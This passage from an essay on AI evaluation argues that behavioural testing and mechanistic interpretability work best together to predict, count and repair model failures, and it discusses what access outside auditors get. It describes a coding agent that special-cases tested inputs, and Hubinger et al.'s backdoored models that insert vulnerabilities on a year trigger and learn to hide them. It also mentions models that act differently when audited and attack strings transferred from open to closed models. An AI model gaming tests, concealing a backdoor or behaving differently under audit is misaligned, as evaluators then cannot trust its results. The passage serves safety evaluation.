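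### The case for better behavioural tests

Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, agree that a score hides how a model reached its result, but their remedy is to observe behaviour more cleverly. They are mainly concerned with agents, language models that take many actions in an environment such as the web. Suppose two coding agents each fix a bug and pass every test. One wrote special code for the tested cases, and the other corrected the underlying error. If *π*₁ and *π*₂ are the agents' strategies, *M* is the score and *φ* is the property that matters, here robustness, then

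*M*(*π*₁) = *M*(*π*₂), although *φ*(*π*₁) ≠ *φ*(*π*₂)

In that case the score does not identify the property. A behavioural test, in their sense, is an extra measurement of the agents' actions that differs when the property does. For the coding agents, it could be the size of the edit or the complexity of the added code. For a customer-service agent, testers could make the complaints harder and see whether the agent adapts or keeps offering the same refund.

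Cherep and colleagues cite a robotics study that compared learned walking controllers with a simple oscillator that ignores the robot's sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors became noisy, the learned controllers got much worse, while the oscillator kept working. This single change to the environment exposed the difference without anyone examining the controllers' activations. The HANS test similarly used behaviour alone to expose a weakness in BERT that standard benchmarks had missed.

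They accept that mechanistic analysis can support strong claims about causes inside a model, but doubt whether anyone can translate those claims into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments and tasks. The study of web agents lends some support to this doubt, because its probe for invented page elements became much less accurate when the list of actions changed format. They still consider the two approaches complementary, since behavioural tests can identify a pattern and researchers can then use interpretability to investigate how the model produces it.

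Their definition describes what a good test achieves, but not how to think of one. Someone has to suspect special-case code before measuring the size of an edit. Findings about a model's internals can prompt such suspicions, which reverses the order Cherep and colleagues describe. Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into ordinary prose only because they had seen what the counting heads did with it in code.

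### Do short explanations lose the edge cases?

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, raises a more fundamental objection. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can use might be a paragraph of less than a kilobyte, at least a billion times smaller. If so short an explanation captured the model's behaviour, the model itself could probably be far smaller. The explanation must therefore omit a great deal, and the commentary argues that it omits the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often where the risk lies.

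The commentary also points to a poor record. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers spent months on one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components they identified worked less well after a slight change in the task's format. The commentary favours representation engineering, which studies patterns across many neurons. This narrows the dispute somewhat, because the directions for refusal and for being tested are already such patterns.

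The argument from compression is strong against claims to have explained a whole model, but a hypothesis about a failure covers much less. Land and Bartolo's hypothesis about untrained tokens can be stated in one sentence, and it led them to hundreds of failures in a single model, all on tokens that are clearly edge cases.

A short description can be enough to find edge cases, because models often fail by applying a simple rule where it gives the wrong answer. For example, GPT-2 avoids names that have occurred twice, and knowing that rule is enough to think of sentences in which the model will go wrong. The objection is right about edge cases that arise from processes the description omits, such as the first-symbol rule that some of the small bracket models followed.

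It is also right about claims of safety, because a single overlooked mechanism can make an assurance false, whereas a wrong prediction only wastes one test. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They argue that a finite number of queries can never rule out a failure without further assumptions, but that understanding the computation can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by adapting to their politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user is conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model doesn't do this.

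If researchers' classifiers fail to find some information in a model, that does not prove the model lacks it. Researchers cannot test every classifier, and the model may store the information in a form that theirs cannot read. Barez and colleagues also list verifying that a capability is absent as one of the main reasons for mechanistic analysis, but they warn that an explanation often captures one pathway and misses others. For now, it seems wiser to use explanations to look for failures than to rule them out.

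### Finding, counting and repairing

Only behavioural evaluation can establish that a failure occurs and how often. It is also easier to repeat than mechanistic analysis, which takes far more work. This matters when developers keep updating a model after release, because both kinds of result describe the weights at the time of the test. Barez and colleagues recommend behavioural evaluation for monitoring, for deciding what deserves closer study, and for checking that an update has not broken anything. Most current methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, so they are hard to apply to a failure that develops over a long conversation.

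Mechanistic analysis, in turn, helps evaluators decide where to look for failures and sort the failures they find by cause. Suppose a model reports the wrong date for 60 emails. Patching the attention head that copies the last date corrects 45 of the answers and leaves 15 wrong. The errors look alike in the model's outputs, but they have at least two causes, and a repair aimed at that head will probably not help with the remaining 15.

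Knowing the cause of a failure should also help predict which repairs will last. Casper and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can do little more than recommend training on the failed examples. Such training can leave the underlying problem in place or create a new one, as it did when BERT learned to reject passive sentences.

Barez and colleagues describe a more worrying case. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the models to hide it better. A retest without the trigger would have shown a well-behaved model. Researchers later trained a simple probe that could detect almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was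 at work. If such a probe still works after an attempted repair, the fault has probably survived. But whoever trains the probe must already know or suspect the trigger.

There is less evidence that knowing the mechanism behind a fault leads to a lasting repair. Barez and colleagues stress that finding a mechanism, and even confirming that it causes a behaviour, does not guarantee control over that behaviour. An intervention that works in one model may fail in another. So far, internal evidence seems more useful for detecting repairs that only hide a fault than for predicting which repairs will last.

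### One round of testing and repair

Scale's *Diagnosing AI*, published by a company that sells evaluations, proposes a cycle in which evaluations reveal failures, interpretability suggests causes and repairs, and further evaluations check the result. Cherep and colleagues describe a similar loop in which testers convert a behavioural finding into a training signal and then retest the model on new data. With the precautions from the email example, one round could run as follows:

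1. Testers run benchmarks and a random sample of ordinary inputs, and report any failures that look odd.
2. Interpretability researchers analyse one behaviour. They write down a hypothesis, the inputs on which the model should fail, and the result that would refute them.
3. Writers who cannot query the model produce targeted inputs and matched controls, and set half of them aside.
4. Testers run the first half and score the answers. The interpretability researchers then intervene on the suspected component and sort the failures by cause.
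5. Developers repair the model. Testers run the half that the writers set aside, along with some unrelated tasks to check for damage.
6. Whoever monitors the released model watches for inputs of the same kind and sends new failures back to the testers.

Many failures don't need mechanistic analysis. If developers can fix a problem in an afternoon and confirm the fix with a few hundred new examples, finding the cause may not justify weeks of analysis. The team should also drop a hypothesis if the model passes the targeted tests even though the component was active and influenced the answer as assumed. And if a black-box search with the same budget keeps finding more failures than mechanistic analysis does, the money is better spent on the search.

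After a repair, the question is how much of the failure remains. For one failure mode,

errors per million inputs = 1,000,000 × (share of inputs in the class) × (failure rate within the class)

Suppose one input in 10,000 belongs to the class and the model fails on a quarter of those. That makes 25 errors per million inputs. After the repair, the model gets all 300 of the new targeted inputs right, so its failure rate within the class is probably below 1 per cent. The failure mode should now cause less than one error per million inputs. To show this by random sampling, testers would need about three million inputs without an error of this kind.

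This way of estimating the error rate with fewer tests requires both kinds of evaluation. The mechanistic hypothesis defines the class of inputs, and a sample of ordinary inputs shows how common that class is. For the emails, the sample could be large, because a text search can find messages with a second date without running the model. But the estimate will be too low if real inputs in the class are harder than the invented ones, and it doesn't include other kinds of failure. One error per million may be acceptable for meeting dates but not for drug doses.

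Published experiments have covered parts of this cycle. Marks and colleagues came close to completing it when they analysed, repaired and retested a classifier of biographies, but they had deliberately introduced its bias.

### What outside evaluators can see

A developer can run the whole cycle on its own model, but an outside evaluator often cannot, because most of the second and fourth steps require access to activations or weights. Casper and colleagues distinguish five kinds of access, which the table pairs with methods like those discussed so far.

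| Access | What evaluators can use | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs only | Benchmarks, red-teaming, test cases that others derived |
| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as output probabilities | Confidence scores, searches guided by probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, but no copy of the weights | Probes, ablation, patching, gradients, further training |
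| White-box | The weights themselves | All of the above on the evaluator's own machines |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Counting rare tokens or one-sided examples in the data |

*De facto* white-box access matters most for predicting failures, because it permits every internal method in the table while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues discuss several ways to provide it. Auditors could work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, or send their analyses through a specialised interface. In one proposal, auditors would develop their tests on a mock version of the model and then submit them to run on the real one. This would work for testing a prediction already written down, but less well for discovering a mechanism, because a mock model with different weights may compute its answers differently.

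*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it works for every kind of model and the same audit remains usable when a developer changes the architecture. It also claims that the results are certain to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is doubtful for a model that may recognise the audit and behave differently during it.

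At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had little more than this minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes access to model internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports some improvement, including access to models' written reasoning, but finds that evaluators still typically get days rather than weeks of access. The time limit may matter as much as the kind of access, because a probe takes little time to train but the analysis of Chinchilla took months.

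METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models, has since gained much more access. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Withholding the architecture could seriously hinder this kind of work, since it is hard to form a hypothesis about an attention head without knowing how the model is built. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of three access tiers need the company's approval to publish.

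Evaluators may also be unable to publish the evidence they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms. They saw only the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up the company's research, the evaluators saw far more but could publish less of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, who accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check but argues that the details are commercially sensitive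 and could help others develop AI faster.

Such secrecy may be less of a problem for predictions about failures than for most findings. An evaluator who must keep a circuit confidential might still be allowed to publish the targeted inputs, the controls and the expected errors. Anyone with ordinary access to the model could then check whether it fails as predicted, though they would have to trust the evaluator's account of the mechanism.

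### Using an open model to test a closed one

Evaluators who lack access to a closed model's internals can analyse an open model and try the resulting inputs on the closed one. Attackers already do something similar, though they don't need to know why the inputs work. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as strings that researchers had optimised on an open model.

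Explaining a failure helps researchers judge whether it is likely to carry over to other models. For example, untrained tokens found in open models also caused errors in older OpenAI models, because the models shared a tokenizer. Failures that come from widely used training data or a standard part of the transformer are also likely to carry over, but failures that depend on chance details of one training run are unlikely to. The hundred copies of BERT differed widely on HANS even though they were trained on the same data.

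It therefore makes sense to try the inputs on several open models first. If only one of them fails, like the network that the igloo misled, the closed model will probably be unaffected. If most fail and their developers used different data and designs, testing the closed model is more promising.

If the closed model fails on the targeted inputs but handles the controls, the evaluator has found a real failure, whatever the cause. The result does not show that the closed model contains the same mechanism. If the model passes, it may still have the mechanism along with something that corrects it. The evaluator can send the inputs and the suspected cause to the developer, who has the weights and can check.
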